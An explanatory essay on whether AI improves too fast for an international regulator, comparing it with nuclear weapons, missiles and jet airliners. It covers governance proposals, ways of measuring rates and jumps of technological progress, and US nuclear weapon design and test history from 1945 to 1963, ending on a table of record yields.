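# The Pace of AI Compared with the Nuclear, Missile and Jet Eras

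## Four technologies and the bodies set up to govern them

Governments use international organisations and treaties to manage several technologies that are dangerous or cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the technical standards that let aircraft fly safely between countries. Since 2023 many people have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence, and critics have replied that AI changes too fast for one. Judging that objection requires knowing how fast nuclear weapons, missiles and jet airliners were changing while governments wrote rules for them, and what "fast" means in each case.

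The nuclear model drew wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The authority they proposed would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also floated an agreed limit on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, which would regulate its pace directly. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, from the research centre GovAI, draws on aviation and shipping instead. It sets out an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulators against international standards, much as ICAO does.

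The idea reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, when Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for international safety standards and the United States opposed any global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Three weeks later around 400 scientists called for a body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters. Accounts differ on how far governments have gone. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries propose an agency to oversee frontier AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter essay in favour of an "ICAO for AI", says that more than 30 countries have agreed only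 to explore whether a new institution is needed.

Critics often raise speed, but usually only as an assertion. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. She lists the "unprecedented speed of AI progress" among the differences that researchers consistently point to, but gives no rate of progress for either technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names three main criticisms of an IAEA for AI: states do not agree on the risk, software is intangible, and the IAEA itself failed. None of the three implies that pace is an obstacle.

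### The technologies

Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei. Fission weapons split heavy nuclei, while thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, also fuse light ones. Engineers express a weapon's explosive energy, or yield, as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. The first fission bombs had yields of thousands of tons (kilotons), and thermonuclear weapons reached millions of tons. Because a military also has to carry the weapon, yield alone is a poor guide to progress, and analysts often use the yield-to-weight ratio, which is yield divided by the weapon's mass. No state can make these weapons without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Afina and Lewis point out in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) that these materials give off measurable signatures and that inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces.

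A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its engines only in the first minutes of flight. Its warhead then coasts along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere for long-range missiles, and falls towards the target. A flight between continents takes about half an hour, while a bomber needs many hours. Range and accuracy are both performance measures, meaning numbers that track how well a technology does its job. Accuracy is usually measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half of a missile's warheads land. Some missiles carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

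Jet airliners are passenger aircraft with turbine engines that fly faster and higher than the propeller aircraft they displaced. Private and state-owned manufacturers sell them to airlines around the world. Before a new type carries passengers, a national authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must examine the design and issue a type certificate approving it as safe.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer trains it by running it over huge amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers along the way. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so older models lose the label as better ones appear. Hatz records another definition, from earlier policy research, under which frontier AI means highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety.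 A regulator would have to choose between the two definitions, because a dangerous model does not become safe when a better one overtakes it.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who makes it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Some firms publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can copy and run these open-weight models.

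### What the governing arrangements do

Since 1957, the IAEA has promoted civil nuclear energy and tried to keep its use peaceful. Its inspectors visit civil sites such as power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons and check that no nuclear material has gone to a military programme. They report to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council if it believes the state is breaking its obligations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency supplies information to the Security Council and to member states but cannot act against an offender itself. Afina and Lewis oppose an IAEA for AI, but they rate the agency's inspections as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

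The obligations come mainly from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under it, five states that had already tested a weapon keep the legal status of nuclear powers and promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other parties promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the treaty contains the commitments, while the IAEA does the technical checking.

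Scholars disagree about how clear a line the inspectors are checking. Klyman and Piliero see hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear work but none in AI, where a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a neurotoxin. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disagrees about nuclear work. She argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where the line lay, and that governments settled it by negotiation. If she is right, the lack of a ready-made line in AI matters less than critics suppose, though a negotiated line takes time to reach and may need renegotiating.

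Test bans restrict nuclear explosions but do not remove existing weapons. The 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground. A later treaty banning all tests has not entered into force. Of all the nuclear agreements, these come closest to directly slowing technical change, because it is harder to prove that a new weapon works without testing it.

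The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced limits on launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which long-range missiles are fired. Negotiators chose launchers partly because a satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads its missile carries or how accurate the missile is. SALT had no inspectorate, and each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors.

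ICAO adopts Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), which fill 19 annexes to its founding convention and cover matters from pilot licensing to air traffic control. It does not certify aircraft. Each of its 193 member states writes the standards into national law and enforces them, and ICAO describes interpreting the standards as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of the state. ICAO audits each state's legislation and resources for oversight. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that it does not audit airlines or airports.

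Proposals for new standards come from accident investigations, states, regional bodies and industry. A panel of experts drafts a recommendation, and the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical advisers, reviews it. States and industry then comment, the Commission revises the text, and the 36 states on the ICAO Council decide whether to adopt it, according to ICAO's account of its standard-making. This process mostly leaves out economic disputes. Regroup Playbook recounts how the founding conference in Chicago in 1944 deadlocked over routes and fares, while the technical subcommittees reached agreement much more easily. Countries have since settled routes and fares largely through bilateral deals.

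The AI proposals borrow selectively from these bodies. Like ICAO, GovAI's proposed organisation would judge national regulators. Governments could then penalise uncertified countries by refusing imports whose supply chains contain AI from those countries. OpenAI's version carries the IAEA's name but could restrict deployment, which neither the IAEA nor ICAO can do. The nearest equivalent to that power belongs to a national certifier such as the FAA.

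### Why an inspector, a negotiator and a certifier need different things from time

An IAEA inspector can largely ignore improvements in warheads, because the job is to account for material, and plutonium is the same substance in every generation of weapon. The work gets harder when more countries build reactors, which adds sites to visit, or when a more compact method of producing the material makes a secret plant easier to hide. Inspectors also have to visit often enough that a state could not remove material and use it between visits.

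AI inspectors would need something to track as nuclear inspectors track plutonium, and the usual candidate is computing power. Klyman and Piliero note that advanced models, like bombs, depend on finite physical inputs, in this case specialised chips that few actors possess in quantity. OpenAI also suggested tracking computing power and energy use, but noted in the same post that the cost of building such systems falls every year. A threshold that catches a dangerous model today could therefore miss an equally dangerous one later, when it takes fewer chips to train. Better warheads never made nuclear inspection harder in this way.

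Treaty negotiators, by contrast, need a text that stays acceptable through years of talks and for years afterwards. Each side accepts the numbers and definitions on the basis of the weapons it knows about. A new design that appears during the talks can change what a government is willing to sign. If it appears after signature, the parties must persuade one another again, and often their legislatures too. Some improvements require no change to the text. For example, a more accurate missile in the same silo still counts as one launcher.

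The aircraft certifier deals with one design at a time and, unlike the other two bodies, can keep a new type from carrying passengers until it issues a certificate. A manufacturer that brings out designs faster lengthens the queue and bears much of the cost of the delay. Novel designs are harder to certify because requirements based on older aircraft may not cover the ways in which a new one can fail. An AI authority with a comparable power to hold back a release could in principle make developers wait for it. Whether governments would grant that power and whether rivals outside the system would also wait are political questions that measurements of AI progress cannot settle.

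### Four kinds of speed

So "AI moves too fast" can mean several things, and four of them need keeping apart.

Improvement is the rate at which a performance measure rises, and change of designs is how often new types replace old ones. Designs can keep changing after improvement has stalled. Manufacturers have produced many new types of airliner since the late 1950s, for example, but today's airliners cruise at roughly the speed of the successful jets of that period.

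Spread is how quickly a technology reaches new owners and users. Nine states hold nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first test, while ChatGPT, by Klyman and Piliero's account, gained 100 million users in months. But owning a bomb is more like possessing an AI model than using a chatbot, and an open-weight release gives the model to anyone with the hardware to run it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds that a developer cannot recall weights once they have left its control. Transferring nuclear technology, by contrast, usually means moving reactors, fuel or scientists across a border, which intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing.

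Regime lag is the time between a technical breakthrough and the founding of the international regime (the treaty, body or agreed rules) that governs it. Röhrlich notes that after the Second World War it took more than a decade to build the first international nuclear authority. Rule cycle is the time an existing body takes to adopt a new rule or amend an old one. Either interval can be long while the other is short.

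The table shows what each kind of speed refers to in each case. Its AI column uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ballistic missiles | Jet airliners | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Yield-to-weight ratio | Range, CEP | Cruising speed | Time horizon, test scores |
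| Change of designs | New warhead types | New missile types, MIRVs | New certified types | New model releases |
| Spread | States with weapons | States with missiles | Airlines and passengers | Users, developers, copies of open-weight models |
| Rule-making | NPT, test bans, IAEA safeguards | SALT | SARPs, national certification rules | National and regional laws, UN talks |

For AI, the international part of the bottom row still consists mostly of meetings. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal session on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Because frontier models have no standing international regulator, there is no rule cycle to measure. Only the regime lag can be measured, and it is still growing.

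## How rates of technological change are measured and compared

Measuring how fast a technology improves requires choosing a performance measure. The most informative ones divide what a device delivers by what it uses up. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008), a set of workshop slides by an MIT engineer, gives the examples of watts per kilogram for an engine and bits per second per dollar for a data link. A bomb's yield-to-weight ratio is also this kind of measure, but an airliner's cruising speed is not, because it ignores the fuel and money needed to reach it.

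Any measure of technological change leaves something out. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that no single figure captures a computer's speed, storage capacity, size and price. They settled for the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, mainly because that figure is available for products as different as beer and transistors.

### Growth rates, doubling times and ceilings

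The same growth can look steady when measured in absolute amounts but slowing when measured in percentages. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn yields, which rose by a fairly constant 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, from roughly 100 bushels to roughly 150. Because the base kept growing, the yearly growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research effort stayed about level over the period, and economists disagree about whether these figures show that new ideas are getting harder to find.

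Most comparisons of technologies use the percentage, because it does not depend on the units. Growth at a constant percentage is exponential, and the easiest way to describe it is by doubling time, the time a measure takes to double at its current rate:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(end value / start value)

The number of doublings is ln(end value / start value) divided by ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by that number. For example, a measure that rises from 10 to 80 in six years doubles three times, to 20, 40 and 80 (2.079 / 0.693 = 3), so its doubling time is two years. Growth of 2% a year means a doubling time of about 35 years, 19% means about four years, and 42% means about two.

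A measured rate of technological change depends on the start and end dates chosen. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the price of solar modules as about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Over those 57 years, the number of watts a dollar buys doubled every 5.1 years on average. From 1980 onwards, the price fell by about 10% a year, a doubling time of nearly seven years. Both figures are correct, so someone could make progress in solar power look faster or slower by choosing the start date.

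Exponential growth cannot go on forever. Physical or economic limits eventually stop a measure from improving, and forecasters often represent this with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. That ceiling is hard to estimate in advance. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Magee fitted a logistic curve to Moore's original data and got a ceiling below 10,000 components. By 2008 the actual number was around a billion.

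Magee accepts that there are limits to improvement, and he offers a reason why some are closer than others. Devices that improve by getting bigger soon reach a practical maximum size (a wind turbine ten kilometres high, for example, would be impractical), while devices that improve by getting smaller have much more room to shrink. That helps to explain why chips kept improving for so long, and it suggests some caution about applying their history to machines that have to lift people or warheads.

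A measure can also reach its maximum while the technology keeps improving. A test scored out of 100 stops registering progress as scores approach 100, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that single AI tests saturate quickly.

### The usual pace of improvement

Nagy and colleagues assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. They took every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data, so the sample is broad but not random. They tested six proposed laws of progress by hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

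Under a generalised version of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls as the total number of units ever made rises. The difference would matter to a government that wanted to slow a technology down. Limiting production would slow progress under Wright's law but not under Moore's, where progress depends only on time.

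Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but it beat Moore's law only narrowly, and the data cannot reliably show which is better. Production grew exponentially in almost every case, and when that happens the two laws predict nearly the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them again and found that when one law forecasts badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. A proper test would need technologies whose production fell sharply, and Nagy and colleagues had data on hardly any.

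They also found that information technologies are less special than people think. Computers improve faster than beer production or offshore gas pipelines, but all three follow roughly the same kind of curve.

Farmer and Lafond, using a very similar collection, list the rate for each technology, and the rates vary widely. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by more than half in an average year, so the amount of sequencing a dollar buys doubled about every ten months. The doubling time was 14 months for hard disks, 17 months for transistors, between six and 35 years for most of the chemicals, and about 35 years for electric cookers. Thirteen of the 66 technologies showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three.

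Across the whole collection, technologies that improved faster also deviated more from their trends. For DNA sequencing, the typical yearly deviation was as large as the trend itself. A short run of data on a fast technology is therefore a weak basis for a forecast, even when the average rate of improvement is high. Changes in the quality of a unit add to the difficulty. A television set from the 1970s and one from the 2000s each count as one unit, although the later set is far better.

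One way around the problem of units is to measure how well a function is performed, regardless of the device used. In 2008, Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress* extended this method from information technology to energy. They divided each field into three functions (storage, transport and transformation) and tracked the performance of the best available technology for each over more than a century. Information technology improved by 19–37% a year and energy technology by 3–13%.

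Koh and Magee attribute the gap in improvement rates between energy and information technologies to physics and design. Energy devices lose heat and run into limits on efficiency. Information devices divide more easily into modules, so engineers can improve one part without redesigning and retesting the rest. Research spending seems to explain less of the gap. Magee's slides compare three industries that each had research budgets of $125 million to $150 million in 1965. By 2004 drug companies were spending $51 billion a year on research and chip makers $28 billion. Yet over the period, Magee's performance measures improved by less than 1% a year for drugs, about 4% for turbines (the engines of jet aircraft) and 35% for chips. Three industries are a small sample, and drug performance is hard to reduce to one number, but the contrast is large.

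Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee estimated improvement rates across nearly the whole US patent system in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, a 2020 preprint revised in 2021. They sorted the patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that serve the same function using the same scientific principles. Only 30 technologies had measured performance records, and those covered less than 15% of patents. For the rest, the researchers estimated the rate from how central a domain's patents are in the network of citations between patents.

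MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that estimates of annual improvement in the later version range from 2%, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216%, for a class of systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Magee puts the rate for computer chips at 42%, and the domains that improve faster are mostly software and algorithms.

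The fastest estimates, which are for software, need care because there is almost nothing to check them against. Singh says that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods. The limited direct evidence on software is somewhat less dramatic. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps that form a fairly smooth curve. Gains of that size on top of hardware gains would still put software well ahead of most technologies.

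The table shows the rates from these studies as doubling times, calculated with the formula above. For Farmer and Lafond's costs, improvement means more output per dollar.

| Source | Technologies | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | Energy functions | 3–13% | 23 to 6 years |
| Koh and Magee | Information functions | 19–37% | 4 to 2.2 years |
| Magee | More than 40 long-run cases | About 1–45% | 70 to 1.9 years |
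| Farmer and Lafond | Most chemicals | 2–13% | 35 to 6 years |
| Farmer and Lafond | Transistors | 65% | 17 months |
| MIT News | 1,757 patent domains (estimates) | 2–216% | 35 years to 7 months |

A jet engine is an energy technology and an AI model is an information technology, so based on these figures one would expect AI to improve several times faster than aircraft, even before looking at any data on AI. A doubling time of a year or two would be fast for industry in general but ordinary for computing.

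Doubling times do not measure how important a doubling is. Doubling the explosive energy per kilogram and doubling the length of task that a model can finish may not be equally important.

### Sizing a jump

An average rate doesn't show whether progress was steady or came in jumps. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about how AI may develop, has made the most systematic search for them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconductors.

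For each trend, the group listed successive records and extended the past curve as a straight line or an exponential, whichever suited the data up to that point. It then estimated how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new record. An advance that would have taken 100 years was a hundred-year jump. Grace also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. A large departure from the best-fitting curve counted for little if the earlier data series was short or noisy.

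Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and five produced robust jumps of between ten and 100 years. Another 48 events departed from the trend by at least ten years, but their records were too unclear to be sure. About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one robust jump of more than a century. Grace says this share is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group chose many of the trends that it suspected contained a jump. She also warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgements.

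The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how much those judgements can matter. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The group had no full record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in. A straight-line or exponential trend fitted to this data puts the *Great Eastern* around 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of the warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

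### The atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile

Three of the ten large jumps came from weapons. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile. The other two are the atomic bomb and the first intercontinental missile. For explosives, AI Impacts used the relative effectiveness factor, which is the weight of TNT needed to match one unit weight of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, the factor for chemical explosives rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had a factor of around 4,500, equivalent to a yield-to-weight ratio of 0.0045 kilotons per kilogram.

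The doubling-time formula gives the jump's size in years. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so the old doubling time was about 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, or about 5,500 years of progress at the old rate. Grace (2015), an earlier post, arrived at about 6,000 years because it counted fewer than two doublings over 1,100 years. Both figures assume exponential growth. If explosives were instead expected to improve by a fixed amount each year, the same numbers would give a jump of about three million years. These figures show only that the earlier trend was useless as a guide. They don't estimate when chemists would have matched the bomb, since chemical explosives could never have done so.

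Grace lists several features that may explain the size of the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered the bomb's source of energy, and a given mass holds far more nuclear energy than chemical energy. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already well worth a huge effort to make one. A nuclear chain reaction also works only above a certain threshold.

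AI Impacts tracked the fastest way to send a military payload across the Atlantic, a record held by ships until 1919 and then by aircraft. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Early ICBMs flew at around 11,000 miles per hour and cut the shortest time for a strike between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. That is a 35-fold gain, or just over five doublings. Because the 1957 date is that of a test, it marks when the capability existed, not when either country could rely on it.

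The transatlantic speed record jumped in 1957 because rockets had gained enough range to make the crossing, not because they had suddenly become faster. A missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a very high initial speed to travel far. The shortest Atlantic crossing takes roughly 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, so any missile with enough range was bound to beat every aircraft by a wide margin on its first crossing. Until then, rockets could improve every year without affecting the transatlantic record. Grace concludes that someone tracking rocket speeds as they caught up with aircraft could have forecast the jump. Someone following explosives would have had no such warning of the atomic bomb.

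The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, followed the missile pattern. It was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, because aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years before one could fly far enough to make the crossing.

### How the choice of measure decides the answer

The atomic bomb is one of the largest jumps on record in explosive effect per kilogram. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive effect per dollar. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power than conventional ones, although Grace describes the cost estimates as very uncertain.

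Both measures are valid. Effect per kilogram determines how many aircraft it takes to destroy a city, because a bomber or missile can lift only so much. The atomic bomb reduced that number to one, which alarmed governments. Effect per dollar determines how much destruction a military budget can buy. By that measure, a finance ministry in 1945 could reasonably have seen the bomb as a continuation of earlier trends, even though a general saw it as a revolution.

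Whether the ICBM looks like a sudden advance depends on the measure. Delivery time across an ocean fell abruptly, while the speed and range of rockets could have improved quite steadily. A narrow record such as "fastest payload across the Atlantic" can pass suddenly from one technology to another.

AI Impacts found the same tendency across its whole collection. Sixteen of its trends followed a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones. The other trends averaged 0.7, and the two about AI contained no substantial jump. This partly reconciles Grace with Koh and Magee, who found no discontinuities in more than a century of energy and information technology, even when one kind of device displaced another. Koh and Magee tracked broad functions, which averaged over the individual devices, while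 AI Impacts searched specifically for discontinuities.

A change in the rate of progress sometimes matters more than a jump. The intensity of artificial light improved by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers. Grace considers the 1943 jump in that record doubtful, but the change of pace is clear. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is also a sign of faster progress to come.

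### Can the patterns be trusted?

Critics of this kind of history argue that a researcher who can choose the technology, the measure and the time window can find any pattern, since every curve looks smooth from close enough. If "progress is gradual" means only that it was gradual by some measure, no event could refute the claim, and it explains nothing. They add that what mattered most about the atomic bomb was that nuclear reactions release about a million times more energy per unit of mass than chemical ones, a fact of physics that nobody could have learned by extending a line through the history of gunpowder. On this view, people who want to know where a technology is heading should study its physical limits rather than its past trends.

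Much of this is right, as the *Great Eastern* shows, but the choice of window affects some results more than others. The bomb's jump would fall below a century of progress only if chemical explosives had been doubling in effectiveness about every nine years before 1945, and they doubled only twice in their thousand-year record. The ICBM result is more sensitive. If we count only aircraft and leave out ships, Grace's figures give an average speed of about 100 miles per hour for the first non-stop crossing and a little over 300 for a 14-hour strike in 1957, a doubling time of some 23 years. The missile's five doublings would then equal about 120 years of progress. This rough estimate is well short of the "hundreds of years" that Grace gets from the longer record, but it is still a very large jump.

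Researchers can also limit their own freedom by choosing the measure before they look at the data and tying it to a decision that somebody has to make. An arms negotiator cares about what one missile can destroy and how long the other side has to react, while a safety inspector might care about the number of flights between accidents. Hindcasting adds another check by testing a law on years that were not used to fit it, which exposes laws that merely fit the past. One of Nagy and colleagues' six laws fitted the known data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

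Estimates of physical limits are useful, but some have misled people. From 1957, physicists thought the leading theory of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later another ceramic did so above 90 kelvin.

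## How quickly nuclear weapon designs changed, 1945 to 1963

The atomic bomb ended the slow trend in chemical explosives, and the performance of nuclear weapons improved quickly over the next eighteen years. Design turnover, the rate at which new types replace old ones, was also high. High turnover does not always mean better performance, since an air force might adopt a bomb because it fits a different aircraft or is safer to store, even if its yield and weight are unchanged.

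Most of the evidence is American. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, notes that historians still have much to learn about the other countries' stockpiles.

### From Fat Man to missile warheads

The two bombs of 1945 were very heavy for their yield. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) lists Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons and 4,400 kg, and Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, at about 20 kilotons and 4,700 kg, which works out to 0.003 and 0.004 kilotons per kilogram. Fat Man got far more energy out of each kilogram of nuclear material, but the rest of the bomb weighed so much that its yield-to-weight ratio was barely higher.

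A production version of Fat Man entered the American stockpile in April 1947. Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* describes it as too large, too heavy and slow to assemble. In 1948 the Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the wartime bombs, tested changes that raised the yield by 75% for the same quantity of nuclear material. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark 4, used these changes from 1949. The Mark 5, which entered the stockpile in May 1952, weighed 3,000 pounds (about 1,400 kg), less than a third as much as Fat Man.

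Smaller "tactical" weapons, meant for the battlefield, soon followed. One was an artillery shell, the W-9, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists at 15 kilotons and 803 to 850 pounds. That is the same yield as the Hiroshima bomb at less than a tenth of the weight.

Thermonuclear weapons arrived in the same years. On 31 October 1952 an experimental device named Mike yielded 10.4 megatons on a Pacific atoll. Mike was too big for an aircraft to carry, but engineers had begun work on two thermonuclear bombs before the test. One of them, the B14, entered the stockpile as an emergency weapon just before the Castle test series began in February 1954. Castle's first shot, Bravo, yielded 15 megatons and remains the largest American test. After seeing the results, the United States put two other bombs, each weighing 21 tons, into full production. It dismantled the B14 and its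 sister design, the B16, which had also been an emergency weapon.

By the late 1950s the American services had nuclear depth charges, land mines and air-to-air rockets. The lightest land mine, which came later, weighed 58.5 pounds (27 kg), according to *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile*, a chapter of a 1980s reference book on American weapons. It could yield as little as 10 tons of TNT. Early missiles such as the Army's Honest John carried warheads adapted from bombs. Intercontinental missiles came next, and the largest, the Titan II, carried a four-ton warhead with a yield of nine megatons.

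In 1962 the United States held a long series of nuclear tests named Dominic, mostly in the Pacific. Wellerstein finds that every American weapon weighing under 1,000 kg with a yield between 100 kilotons and a megaton dates from after 1962. He infers that these warheads probably relied on design advances first used in Dominic. They were light enough for one missile to carry several.

### Counting the designs

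Sources disagree about how many types of warhead the United States made. Norris and colleagues count 71 types in 40 years, fitted to 116 weapon systems, plus 30 that the government cancelled or suspended during development. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* gives 85 types designed and tested by 1983, of which 60 entered service. Norris later put the total at about 100, which probably includes the cancelled designs, since 71 and 30 add up to 101. New designs can hardly explain the increase, because American production ended in 1990.

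Warhead numbers offer a rough guide to the pace before 1963, which none of these totals gives. The United States numbered its designs consecutively, including those it later cancelled. The numbers reached 53 by about 1963, or nearly three new designs a year. After that they rose by between one and two a year, reaching 88 in the late 1980s. This count misses smaller changes, such as the several modifications to the B28 bomb of 1958, which kept its number.

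Work on a new warhead took one to four years. The B18, a high-yield fission bomb, entered full-scale development in August 1952 and the stockpile in July 1953. Work on the warhead for the Genie air-to-air rocket lasted from 1954 to 1957, and work on the one for Honest John lasted from 1954 to 1958.

Some designs stayed in service for barely longer than they took to develop. The military retired its high-yield fission bombs in less than three years because thermonuclear bombs were more efficient. It had built 80 W-9 shells by November 1953 and replaced them all with a newer shell by May 1957. Other designs lasted much longer. One artillery shell, first deployed in 1956, was still in service in 1983.

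### Counting the tests

The table gives the number of nuclear tests each year, from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The American figure for 1963 includes four joint tests with Britain.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–50 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1951 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 1952 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 1953 | 11 | 5 | 18 |
| 1954 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
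| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 33 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 50 |

These add up to 600 tests, almost a third of them in 1962. The gap after 1958 is due to a moratorium that the United States and the Soviet Union observed until September 1961 while they negotiated over a test ban.

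The number of nuclear tests is a poor measure of the number of new designs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) classifies 890 of the 1,149 American detonations up to 1992 as weapons-related. Most of the others were done to measure the effects of explosions or to check that a weapon would not go off by accident. If Norris and colleagues' count of 71 types is right, there were about a dozen weapons-related detonations for each type that entered service.

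The moratorium also did not stop new types of weapon from appearing. Wikipedia's *B41 nuclear bomb* dates production of the Mk-41, a very large thermonuclear bomb, from September 1960 to June 1962. The bomb therefore relied on American tests from before the moratorium, the last of which took place nearly two years before production began.

### The largest yield

The Department of Energy lists the yield of the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as 21 kilotons and that of the Bravo test, in February 1954, as 15 megatons. Yield grew by a factor of about 714, or nine and a half doublings in 103 months, which is an average of one doubling about every 11 months.

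The rise behind this average was very uneven, and the next table breaks it into steps. The table leaves out a record of 81 kilotons that stood for only a month in 1951. The last step ends with the Soviet Tsar Bomba, the largest weapon ever tested, at about 50 megatons.

| Step | Largest yield so far | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to April 1948 | 21 to 49 kilotons | 1.2 | 27 months |
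| April 1948 to May 1951 | 49 to 225 kilotons | 2.2 | 16 months |
| May 1951 to October 1952 | 225 kilotons to 10.4 megatons | 5.5 | 3 months |
| October 1952 to February 1954 | 10.4 to 15 megatons | 0.5 | 30 months |
| February 1954 to October 1961 | 15 to 50 megatons | 1.7 | 53 months |

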